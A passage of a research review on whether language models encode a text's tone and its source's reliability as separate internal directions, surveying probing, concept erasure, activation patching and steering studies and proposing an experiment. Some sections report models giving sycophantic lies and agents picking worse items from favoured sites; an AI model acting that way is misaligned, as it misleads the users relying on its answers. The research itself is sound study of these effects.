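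Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* how badly a direction can fail this kind of test. They looked for a direction in GPT-2 that separates singular from plural subjects, using sentences in which 95% of the singular subjects came in simple constructions and 95% of the plural ones in complex constructions. At one layer, the difference of averages correctly classified 93.3% of new sentences with the same mix, 50.0% with a balanced mix, and 6.0% with the association reversed. The direction had picked up sentence complexity and almost nothing about number. An ordinary probe got 19.2% on the reversed mix. Their own method, which learns one direction common to both kinds of sentence and a separate correction for each, reached 84.5% with the common direction alone.

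The association in that experiment was far stronger than the one between rudeness and unreliability. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation between positive sentiment and scientific subject matter in artificial sentences. Their probes recovered the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and did worse at higher ones. Trained probes therefore seem fairly safe at a correlation of 0.1, but any correlation tilts the difference of averages. In the two-feature model, a least-squares probe recovers *u* and *v* exactly. If noise obscures the features, the probe shifts toward the difference of averages, because the other property becomes useful evidence when the signal is weak.

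Another version of the test trains a probe in only one condition and applies it in another. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained truth probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on every topic in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where success meant only doing better than chance. Similarly, training a reliability probe on civil texts and testing it on rude ones would show whether the same direction works in both tones. Since results can differ this much between models, entanglement found in one small model may not hold for a larger one.

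### What control tasks can rule out

Even with balanced texts, a probe may learn a task by memorising examples, and its accuracy is then weak evidence of how the model organises the information. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity.

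| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo's representations.

Because reliability ratings attach to whole websites, a probe can score well by identifying the outlet and using a memorised rating. A control for this would assign each outlet a random rating and test whether a probe learns the random ratings as well as the real ones. Testing on outlets absent from the training data also helps, because the probe can't have memorised their ratings.

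A control task cannot detect whether a probe has confused reliability with tone. A probe that predicted reliability only by counting insults would do well on the real ratings and poorly on the random ones, so it would look selective. Bao and colleagues used another control with the same limitation, replacing a model's trained weights with random ones. Their truth probes scored 1.0 on the trained model but between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomized one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. This shows that the probes depended on something the model had learned, which could include tone.

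Researchers also disagree about whether random labels are a good comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed random label produces a trivial task that looks nothing like natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the probe's help, which avoids tuning the probe against a control task.

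### Removing one property and reading the other

If reliability and civility share a representation, deleting one should damage the other, but deletion can also cause damage when they share nothing. This can happen with null-space projection, an older technique that trains a probe for the unwanted property, deletes the probe's direction from the activations and repeats until no probe can detect the property. Applied to the four texts in the margin example, it would delete the direction that mixes reliability and civility equally. The civil, reliable text at (1, 1) would move to (0, 0) and lose its civility along with its reliability.

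Kumar and colleagues showed this on real data. They built classifiers that did not use a particular property, so removing it should have made no difference. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Whenever the property correlated at all with the task in the data used for removal, the classifier eventually did no better than guessing. On two sets of tweets, where the properties were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping the removal early could leave a classifier that relied on the property more than before. They concluded that one popular test, which treats a drop in performance after removal as proof that the model used the property, gives false positives.

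Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues answered part of this criticism in *LEACE* (2023). Their method calculates the edit directly from averages and covariances, without repeated probing. It makes the average activation identical for texts with and without the property. They prove that this is necessary and sufficient to stop every linear probe from doing better than a constant guess. Of all the edits that achieve this, theirs changes the activations least on average. To remove part-of-speech information from the model BERT, it deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of null-space projection deleted 360 and still left some of the information behind.

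They also deleted an equal number of random dimensions to test whether the damage was specific. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, random deletion left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte, while removing part-of-speech information at every layer raised it to 1.73. An earlier removal method raised it to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model depends on this information. A reliability experiment needs the same comparison with random deletion.

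Precise erasure still cannot get around a correlation between the properties. In the two-feature model, erasing reliability this way leaves a single number, *C* − *rR*. With *r* = 0.1, the four kinds of text get these values:

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Rude | −1.1 | −0.9 |

The reliable and unreliable texts both average zero, given how common each kind of text is, so a linear probe on the whole sample finds no trace of reliability. Among the civil texts alone, however, 0.9 still means reliable and 1.1 unreliable. With *r* = 0.77, the civil reliable texts would sit at 0.23 and the rude unreliable ones at −0.23, so any noise would make their tones hard to tell apart. The civility reading would get worse even though the model had kept the features separate.

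He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when two yes-or-no labels are associated, no edit can hide one from linear probes both in the whole sample and within each group of the other, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the other. They tested this on chest X-rays by erasing information about whether the patient had a chest tube, then probing for a collapsed lung. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. Erasure cut a linear probe's score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, where 0.5 is guessing. When they erased the tube information separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, the score was 0.865.

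The problem is small when the association is weak. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly related, the part of the loss that the association explains averaged only 0.011 to 0.014. The natural correlation between tone and reliability is closer to these pairs than to the X-rays. So if erasing reliability from a reasonably representative sample made civility much harder to read, correlation alone would be unlikely to explain it. Using a balanced sample, or erasing reliability within each tone, would strengthen the case for a shared representation.

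*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes a variant that erases one property while keeping the activations' covariance with a second. It is useful for preserving civility, but not for testing whether civility survives by itself. All of these methods also leave nonlinear traces. After erasure, small neural networks still recovered the facial attributes with scores of 0.863 to 0.903, and a language model's later layers are also nonlinear. A reliability judgement that survives the erasure of tone may therefore still depend on tone.

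### Patching and steering

A property that can be read from a model's activations may have no effect on its output, so a full test has to change the activations and check whether the output changes. One way to do this is activation patching, which Liao and Cao used for mastheads and sourcing. But patching a whole layer copies everything in it, so tone and reliability could both transfer from layer 20 without sharing any features.

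A narrower patch is more informative. The researcher runs the model on a civil and a rude version of the same text, copies only the component along the tone direction from the rude run into the civil one, and asks the model how reliable the text is. If the answer changes, tone affects the reliability judgement. To test whether reliability affects the tone judgement, the researcher copies the reliability component between a reliable and an unreliable version and asks the model about tone.

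Steering requires similar care in choosing the direction. In the two-feature model with *r* = 0.1, the difference-of-averages direction for civility is *ru* + *v*, so raising civility by 1 also raises reliability by 0.1. With *r* = 0.5, reliability would rise by 0.5. This coupling comes from the direction the researcher chose for the intervention. In a sound experiment, the researcher computes the direction from balanced texts, compares its effects with those of random directions of the same length, and measures both politeness and accuracy at each steering strength.

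Mueller and colleagues found large side effects even under good conditions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a longer list of numbers, or features, most of them zero, in the hope that each stands for one concept. For each value of voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter, they amplified the best-matching feature and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts changed. Their selectivity measure, unlike Hewitt and Liang's, divides the effect on the intended concept by the summed effects on all the others. It averaged 0.29 in one standard type of autoencoder for the model Pythia-70M, so the side effects added up to more than three times the intended effect. Raising the correlation in the autoencoder's training text from 0.1 to 0.9 left the average almost unchanged at 0.31, which suggests that correlated data was not the main cause.

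Amplifying two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interact, yet each one still affected several concepts. Therefore, if steering a model to be politer also makes it produce more errors, the behaviours are coupled, but other evidence is needed to show that the model represents the two properties together.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

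The studies above supply the parts of the direct test that is still missing for source reliability and tone. The design would take one set of facts and vary three things independently:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet | The Courier | The Insider |
| Sourcing cues | "Page 4 of the inspection report lists corrosion in two of the eight cables." | "People close to the matter describe corrosion in two of the eight cables." |
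| Tone | "Please use Station Road, and thank you for your patience." | "Use Station Road, you idiots." |

This gives eight versions of every story, all reporting the same two corroded cables. The insult must not add a claim. For example, accusing the works committee of hiding the report since March would change the content as well as the tone. Testing several wordings of each tone, including a curt one without insults, would show whether an effect comes from rudeness or from particular words.

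Outlets are harder to handle. A model may have learned that a real low-rated site writes rudely, in which case the site's name already carries information about tone. An invented outlet avoids this if the prompt describes its record of accuracy, but then the model's only evidence of the outlet's reliability is a sentence in the prompt. Using both real and invented outlets would be safer.

After each text, the researcher would ask the model separately how often the outlet is accurate, whether the text cites named sources or records, how polite it is and how likely the main claim is to be true. Some effect of tone on the last answer would be reasonable, like the drop from 80% to 77% in the earlier calculation. The experiment must therefore be precise enough to distinguish a drop of 3 points from one of 20. If the gap between the civil and rude versions varied across stories with a standard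 deviation of 20 points, 500 stories would give a standard error of 0.9 points, which is enough.

The three main explanations make different predictions about the model's internals. "One-way influence" here means that a separate tone feature affects the model's reliability judgement, but not the reverse.

| Test | Separate features | One shared feature | One-way influence of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
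| Cosine of directions from balanced texts | Near 0 | Near 1 | Near 0 in early layers, possibly higher later |
| Reliability probe on conflicting cells | As accurate as elsewhere | Close to guessing | Accurate in early layers, less so later |
| Tone probe on conflicting cells | As accurate as elsewhere | Close to guessing | As accurate as elsewhere |
| Erase tone, then read reliability | No change | Reliability hard to read | Still readable, with fewer errors on conflicting cells |
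| Patch in rudeness | Only the tone rating changes | Both ratings change | Both ratings change |
| Patch in unreliability | Only the reliability rating changes | Both ratings change | Only the reliability rating changes |
| Steer toward rudeness while writing | Ruder, equally accurate | Ruder and less accurate | Ruder, perhaps less accurate |
| Steer toward unreliability while writing | Less accurate, equally civil | Less accurate and ruder | Less accurate, equally civil |

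Patching in rudeness separates the first explanation from the other two, but telling a shared feature from a one-way influence also requires patching in unreliability. Real models may match no column exactly, for instance if their features partly overlap, so the size of each effect matters as much as whether it exists.

All eight versions test a finished model, so they could miss an effect of tone on what the model learned in training. To test for that, one could repeat Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with courteous and insulting openings in place of the random tags. Courteous openings would introduce the correct definitions in half of the runs, and insulting openings would introduce them in the other half. If a model learned less from the definitions with insulting openings even when those were the correct ones, its association of rudeness with unreliability must have come from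 its earlier training.

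## How does a model represent the reliability of a source?

Liao and Cao's study of news screenshots is the published experiment closest to this eight-version design. They varied the outlet and the article independently and measured the effects inside a model, but they did not vary tone by itself.

### One article under eight mastheads

Liao and Cao wrote six neutral news articles, on topics such as a reservoir and a telescope, and made screenshots of each under eight mastheads. They showed the screenshots to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" The model had to answer with one word, yes or no.

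Before answering, a model computes a score *z* for every possible next token. Liao and Cao subtracted the score for "No" from the score for "Yes", which gives the log-odds of the two answers:

$$\text{credibility} = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}} = \ln\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

At a credibility of 0, the two answers are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7. The table compares the average scores with Media Bias/Fact Check's factual-reporting ratings, where 0 is the best.

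| Outlet | Professional rating | Credibility in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 0.0 | 5.80 |
| The New York Times | 1.4 | 6.32 |
| The Guardian | 1.8 | 4.42 |
| BBC | 2.1 | 3.91 |
| The Sun | 5.0 | −0.66 |
| Daily Mirror | 6.0 | 1.06 |
| Daily Mail | 7.1 | 1.48 |
| National Enquirer | 8.0 | −4.59 |

The scores span 10.91 points. "Yes" was about 550 times as likely as "No" under the New York Times masthead, while "No" was about 100 times as likely as "Yes" under the National Enquirer's. The rank correlation with the professional ratings is 0.88, but its confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00 because there are only eight outlets. Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the top four outlets and the bottom four. A model that put the right outlets in each half and ordered them at random within each half would average a correlation of 0.76. The model ranks The Sun, the Mirror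 and the Mail in the reverse of the raters' order.

The reputable outlets appeared in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid one, but without a masthead, scores for the two layouts differed by only about 1 point. When Liao and Cao showed the outlet's logo and hid its name, the scores still spanned 7.08 points. The outlets also kept the same order when the articles were translated into Chinese and Spanish, and on screenshots of real news sites. So the model has evidently learned something about the outlets themselves.

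The model may have learned the outlets' tone as well as their reliability. All four low-rated outlets are tabloids, which tend to write sensationally, and the four high-rated ones are more restrained. If the model had learned to recognize tabloids rather than inaccurate outlets, its scores would look much the same. To separate tone from reliability, the set would need an accurate outlet that writes coarsely and a polite one that regularly publishes falsehoods.

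### Where in the model the judgement forms

A simple probe that sorted the outlets into high and low credibility was perfectly accurate at every layer, including the first. But it probably just relied on the outlets' names, because similar probes in a control task learned random labels for the outlets with 64% accuracy. Liao and Cao therefore trained another probe to predict the credibility score, testing it each time on an outlet left out of training. This probe worked best at layer 19 of 28, where it explained 79% of the variance.

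They then used activation patching to find out where this information affects the answer. They ran the model on an article under the Daily Mail masthead and copied the final token's activation into a run on the same article under the National Enquirer masthead. A transfer of 1 means the patched run gave the same score as the Daily Mail run.

| Layer | Transfer |
|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 |
| 18 | 0.05 |
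| 19 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.54 |
| 21 | 0.85 |
| 24 | 0.90 |
| 28 | 1.00 |

The model produces its answer from the final token, so patching that token has no effect until information about the masthead has reached it. This happens mostly at layers 19 to 21. In InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, transfer rises at about the same relative depth, roughly two-thirds of the way through. The two models may therefore compute this judgement in a similar way.

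### The outlet against the article

To compare outlet with content, Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article with the same facts and nearly the same length. The well-sourced version named its sources, cited public records and hedged its claims. The "red-flag" version relied on anonymous sources, cited no records and framed the story sensationally.

| | Well-sourced article | Red-flag article |
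|---|---|---|
| Reputable masthead | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| Disreputable masthead | −1.00 | −4.21 |

On average across the table, the outlet's masthead changed the score by 5.83 points and the article changed it by 3.25, a ratio of 1.79 (confidence interval 1.41 to 2.36). The score was still positive for a reputable outlet with a red-flag article and still negative for a disreputable outlet with a well-sourced one.

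Liao and Cao describe this as the outlet overriding the evidence, which seems a little strong because they asked whether this was a credible news *source*. Somebody answering that question should probably give the outlet more weight than a single article. Asking whether the cables had really snapped would be a better test of whether the outlet overrides the evidence. The ratio of the outlet's effect to the article's also depends on the materials. Comparing the Guardian with the BBC would have made the outlet's effect tiny, and a more absurd red-flag article might have made the article's effect much larger. Across seven models the ratio varied from 0.44 to 3.44, and in two of them the article mattered more than the outlet.

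The model had the information about the article's sourcing when it produced this result, but by default gave that information less weight. The masthead barely changed its answer about sourcing (an effect of −0.13 in standardized units, against 4.71 for the version of the article). When Liao and Cao told the model to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet, the gap between reputable and disreputable mastheads shrank by 89% and the article's effect rose from 3.29 points to 8.02.

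The experiment provides limited evidence about tone because the red-flag articles changed the sourcing and the style together. Some of the 3.25-point content effect could come from the anonymous sources and some from the sensational framing, and the design can't separate the two.

In one of their control experiments, they changed only one attribution in the article, from a named expert who had reviewed public records to an anonymous "person familiar with the matter". In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this had about a tenth of the effect of swapping the whole article. So one anonymous source accounts for little of the content effect, and the rest could come from the other missing attributions and records or from the style. Even if it all came from style, sensational writing is different from rude writing. The rude Courier text, for example, insults the works committee but reports the corrosion quite soberly.

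### Outlet and content at the same layers

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism appears to be that the effects of outlet and content transfer almost equally well in patching. Liao and Cao report averages of 0.76 and 0.75 across three layers, and the two values are close at every layer they report.

| Layer | Transfer of the outlet's effect | Transfer of the content's effect |
|---|---|---|
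| 18 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 19 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 21 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 26 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Information from the masthead and from the article reaches the final token at the same depth, but the masthead makes a bigger difference there. This is good evidence that the masthead's larger effect doesn't come from having a route to the answer that the article lacks.

The patching result is much weaker evidence that the model represents outlet and sourcing together, because patching copies everything in the activation. Neither effect can transfer before the model starts to collect information at the final token, and both must transfer completely at the last layer. Two separate features that reached that token at layers 18 to 21 would therefore produce the same curves. The two effects are also nearly additive, since a well-sourced article raised the score by 3.29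 points under a reputable masthead and by 3.21 under a disreputable one. A model that kept outlet and sourcing separate until it added them to answer the question would behave the same way. Tone could also be part of that sum without sharing a feature with outlet or sourcing.

Liao and Cao also looked for the credibility signal in individual features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 20 and found one feature that was active for the National Enquirer, The Sun and the Daily Mirror. Adding this feature's direction to a run on the New York Times lowered the newspaper's credibility score by as much as 3.63 points. Adding the direction of an opposite feature, active for the Times, Reuters and the BBC, raised the National Enquirer's score by 1.62 points.

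The researchers then steered the model with the low-credibility direction whenever an article carried a reputable masthead. On red-flag articles, the gap in scores between reputable and disreputable mastheads fell from 5.79 to 3.44 (41%). This came entirely from a drop in the reputable outlets' scores, because the researchers did not steer the model on the other outlets. Any direction that made the model more likely to answer "No" would also have narrowed the gap, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the credibility judgement, but not that it specifically removes the outlet's influence. The model's sensitivity to the article's content also fell by a quarter. On reputable outlets not used to choose the feature, such as NPR and Al Jazeera, the direction had 61% of its original effect per unit.

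An easy extension would be to run this autoencoder on civil and rude articles without mastheads. If insults activated the National Enquirer feature in an accurate article, that would be fairly direct evidence of entanglement. If only the masthead activated it, the tabloid explanation would look less likely.

### Reviews that readers found trustworthy

A text can also seem credible without a known outlet behind it. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, used 1,400 personal accounts of buying and using products, which readers had rated for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. They split the ratings into high and low, gave the accounts to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and told each model to judge whether each account seemed trustworthy. They then trained a separate probe on every attention head, a small unit within a layer that moves information between tokens.

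The best heads predicted the readers' ratings with 66.5% accuracy in Llama, 61.8% in Qwen and 66.9% in Mistral. These figures are hard to interpret because each is the highest among many heads, 1,024 each in Llama and Mistral and 784 in Qwen. Each probe was tested on the held-out fifth of the accounts, about 280 cases. If high and low ratings were equally common and the probes' predictions were random and independent, the best of 1,000 probes would score about 60%. Qwen's result is barely above that. Llama's and Mistral's are clearly higher, and fine-tuning on the ratings, which involved no choice among heads, brought all three models to between 63% and 67%. So there is probably a real but modest signal.

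A classifier that only counted words might do as well as Yeo and colleagues' probes. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that every probe score needs to be compared with such a baseline, which he calls a floor. In one of his examples, probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg got 92% to 98% using only short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, with no language model. Yeo and colleagues report no such baseline, so their probes may have detected only the vocabulary of trusted reviews.

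Yeo and colleagues also probed for how the writers had felt about the experience. Fairness, certainty and joy were among the easiest properties to detect, and the researchers connect this with psychological theories in which such appraisals help people decide whom to trust. But they trained a separate probe for each property, so their results don't show whether the directions for joy and trustworthiness overlap. To find out, one would have to compare the directions, or use the joy probe to predict trust among reviews that were equally fair and certain.

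The larger limitation for this question is that nobody checked whether the reviews were accurate. Readers would presumably rate a warm, confident lie highly. If so, a probe that predicted their ratings perfectly would give the civil Insider text a high score, and that score would be correct by the study's standard. The probe would have learned a human association between tone and trust, which could exist in a model that also represents source reliability accurately and separately.

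### Choosing between labelled sources

Models that read only text also respond strongly to the name of a source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed on them, while the smaller ones had weaker preferences.

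A further experiment used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that pairs left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news. Swapping the outlet names among the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those outlets' names appeared on articles from right-leaning outlets. The result is hard to interpret as a measure of reliability, because preferring an outlet for its politics would lead to similar choices as preferring it for its accuracy.

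Khan and colleagues also tested whether the models prefer outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text. They counted these appearances in ten large collections of training text. The counts did not match the models' rankings, so they do not explain the preferences on their own. Fox News appeared near the phrase in many documents but ranked low, while the BBC and CNN appeared near it in few and ranked high.

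Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference, and sometimes strengthened it. Liao and Cao, by contrast, got an 89% reduction from a prompt. The tasks differ in several ways, but one plausible reason is that Liao and Cao's prompt told the model to use the evidence in the article instead. An instruction only to be unbiased doesn't specify how to choose between three articles on the same event.

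In an October 2026 follow-up, *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues found similar preferences when models run their own searches. They had twelve models look for products, hotels and academic papers, and compared items that met the same requirements at the same position in the list. They classified each website as preferred, avoided or neutral for each model. They then examined pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the model selected only one of the two. The model chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, 19% when both sites were neutral, and 2% when the worse item came from an avoided site and the better one from a preferred site. These figures are medians across models and domains.

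The items could still have differed in unmeasured ways, so the researchers also swapped the site names while keeping titles and descriptions fixed. The same item did better with the preferred name in all 36 combinations of model and domain, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

Song and colleagues went further than Khan and colleagues in showing how such a preference can arise. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 choices between two products, each labelled with one of two invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis. The training always rewarded choosing the better product, which carried the same shop's name, for instance Kelto, in 80% of the choices. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when both products were equally good. When that shop had the better product in only half of the training choices, the models developed no preference. An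 80% split corresponds to a correlation of 0.6, far above the 0.1 between rudeness and unreliability in tweets, so the same training might have little effect at the lower correlation.

The models relied more on the source when information was missing. When a shopper asked for a low price and neither listing gave one, five models chose the preferred shop's product 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the same suitable price to both listings lowered these rates by 3 to 28 percentage points. If tone works the same way, this result supports the earlier prediction that tone matters most where a text offers little other evidence.

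These experiments varied the name of the source but not the tone of the message. They show that what a model has learned about a source can affect its choices when the content is fixed, as one would expect if the model represents source reliability. Testing a rude message from a preferred source would also have been useful.

### The truth of a statement

A truth probe is meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Unlike a probe for source reliability, a good truth probe should give "Two of the eight cables are corroded" the same score whether it appears in the Courier or the Insider. Truth probes are still relevant because researchers have studied them more than any other internal measure of accuracy and have checked how far they depend on wording.

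Garg compared Marks and Tegmark's published truth probes for two sizes of Llama 2 with a classifier that uses only the wording. Both were trained on one kind of statement and tested on another.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
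| City locations, plain | City locations, negated | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

In the top two rows, the probes must be using information that the wording alone does not reveal. In the last row, the wording classifier gets every answer wrong because number words that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false. The probe on the 13B model does almost as badly because its training statements did not require it to distinguish truth from that pattern. Accuracy also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on plain statements but systematically labeled false negated statements true and true ones false. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

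A change of style is a closer parallel to rudeness than negation, which changes what a sentence claims. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model write each question in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, a clinician's shorthand, and casual internet language with fillers such as "tbh" and "lol". They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing.

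The probes averaged 0.775 on new textbook questions, which is 0.275 above guessing, and scored 0.095 lower on the other three styles. The change of style therefore removed about a third of their advantage over guessing. Training on all four styles recovered much of that loss. Mishra and colleagues call the truth direction largely robust to style, pointing out that moving to other exam collections lowered scores more, by 0.12 and 0.21.

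AUROC also cannot detect a uniform tone effect. If casual wording lowered every answer's truth score by the same amount, correct answers would still outrank incorrect ones written in the same style, and AUROC would not change. Yet one would expect this uniform drop if the model treated casual wording as a sign of falsehood.

Mishra and colleagues report that, in one model, the probe's best cutoff for separating correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, so a given score did not mean the same thing in textbook prose as in the other styles. The scores may really shift with style, or the probe may be badly calibrated, with outputs crowded near 0 and 1, where small changes can move the best cutoff a long way. Comparing the average score of the same answer in each style would show which explanation is right, and adding a rude version would extend the test to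 civility.

Unusual text can lower a probe's accuracy, so a drop in accuracy on rude text would not by itself be evidence of entanglement. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, reordering words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. True and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like the models' training data. The researchers retrained the probes on the altered text, so a mismatch between the probes' training and test data cannot explain this. A model that had seen few insults in careful technical writing might have trouble with the rude Courier text for the same reason, without associating rudeness with falsehood. Entanglement would shift the probe's scores in one direction, making rude statements score as more false whether or not they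 are.

Truth probes also react to sentences that have no bearing on the statement. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) put premises in front of a claim such as that New York's days are shortest in December. Some premises supported the claim, some came from an unrelated topic, and some were random characters. For probes trained on claims alone, an unrelated or random-character premise often moved the score about as far as a relevant one did. Training with premises roughly halved the effect in Llama 2 7B. An opening such as "Dear neighbours, we hope you are all well" might therefore change a truth score merely because it is extra text. A test of courtesy would need a neutral opening of the same length for comparison.

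According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truth probes transfer well between most kinds of statement, including ethical and fictional ones, but fail on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training on all the kinds together restored good performance, so a more general direction exists. The fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot moved sycophantic lying further from the other kinds. If warmth leads to inaccuracy mainly through such lies, a probe trained only on plain facts might miss the cases that matter most here.

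News poses a further problem because a model often has no knowledge of the events it reads about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that most truth probes classify every statement as either true or false. In sixteen models they found a distinct signal for statements that are neither, such as claims about invented towns. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, counted such unfamiliar statements as true when training a probe, and up to 40% of its truth judgements flipped. Doing the same with well-known fiction flipped at most 8.2%. They changed the labels, not the wording, so this doesn't test style, but it suggests that truth directions are least stable for subjects missing from the model's training. No model can have learned in training how many of the Mill Lane footbridge's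 cables snapped, so a truth probe that separated the Courier's account from the Insider's would have to be using the sourcing, the outlet's name or the tone.

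## Is rudeness a separate direction, and does steering along it change truthfulness?

Researchers can extract a direction for rudeness from a language model, and steering along it makes the model ruder. Nobody seems to have steered a model along that direction alone and checked its answers against the facts. The closest studies either steer toward rudeness and measure only rudeness, or steer against bias or hallucination (making things up, or contradicting the text the model is supposed to answer from) and measure many side effects.

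### What a direction for rudeness contains

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a persona vector for impoliteness from OLMo-3-7B by taking the difference between the model's average activations for impolite and polite versions of a fictional man called Alex. In one pair of descriptions, the impolite Alex "has zero patience for social niceties", while the polite Alex takes great care with people's feelings.

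To test the vector, the researchers gave the model 20 new situations with no description of Alex's character. While the model wrote, they added the vector at layer 16, scaled to half the typical length of an activation there. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the results for impoliteness from 0 to 100. In the model at the end of pretraining, adding the vector raised the average score by 38 points. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large as random directions of the same strength, or directions of the same strength computed from the same continuations with shuffled labels. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 65 of 68 clear-cut comparisons of impoliteness, so the scores are probably sound.

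It is less clear what else the vector contains. A difference of averages keeps everything that distinguishes the two Alexes, and the impolite one is candid as well as rude, since his description adds that he "says exactly what he thinks, directly and without softening". If the vector includes candour, steering toward impoliteness could make a model more honest, contrary to what the correlation in web text would suggest. The definition of impoliteness also covers brusqueness, so it would fit the curt but accurate notice "Bridge shut. Two cables corroded. Use Station Road."

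The sycophancy prompts add to the problem. The sycophantic Alex warmly echoes people, while his honest counterpart won't change his view just because somebody is annoyed. Warmth therefore appears on the polite side of one vector and the dishonest side of the other, which alone could make the two vectors overlap. Extracting the politeness vector from civil and rude versions of the same facts, as with the bridge stories, would largely avoid this, since both versions would be equally candid.

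### When the direction appears in training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction on 17 saved copies of the model from different points in pretraining, and on the later versions trained to hold conversations. The table shows how many points each vector added to its own trait in the version it came from.

| Stage of training | Impolite | Evil | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | 16.9 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
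| 415 billion tokens | 27.1 | 15.6 | 42.5 |
| End of pretraining (6.08 trillion) | 38.1 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| After training on example conversations | 2.5 | 32.3 | 41.5 |
| After training on preferred answers | 17.8 | 17.2 | 26.1 |
| Final chat model | 20.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 |

All three vectors were usable after 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of pretraining. Before that, most continuations were too incoherent to use, so the model may have represented the traits even earlier. In Apertus-8B, the other model in the study, the impoliteness vector already worked at the first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The individual figures are noisy. For example, the sycophancy effect jumps from 7 points at 210 billion tokens to 42 at 415 billion, the next checkpoint measured.

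This timing matters for how a model could come to link tone with reliability. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the model needed a marker it could recognise while learning facts. OLMo-3 could represent rudeness for more than 99% of its pretraining, so rudeness could have served as such a marker for nearly everything the model learned. These experiments don't test whether it did.

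After training on example conversations, the effect of the impoliteness vector fell from 38 points to 2.5, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the effects for evil and sycophancy rose. This is some evidence that impoliteness is separate from the other two traits. If impoliteness and evil were a single property, one would expect both effects to fall. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the drop to the polite style of the example conversations. However, vectors may be easier to extract from a model that has learned to follow instructions, which would inflate the figures for evil and sycophancy.

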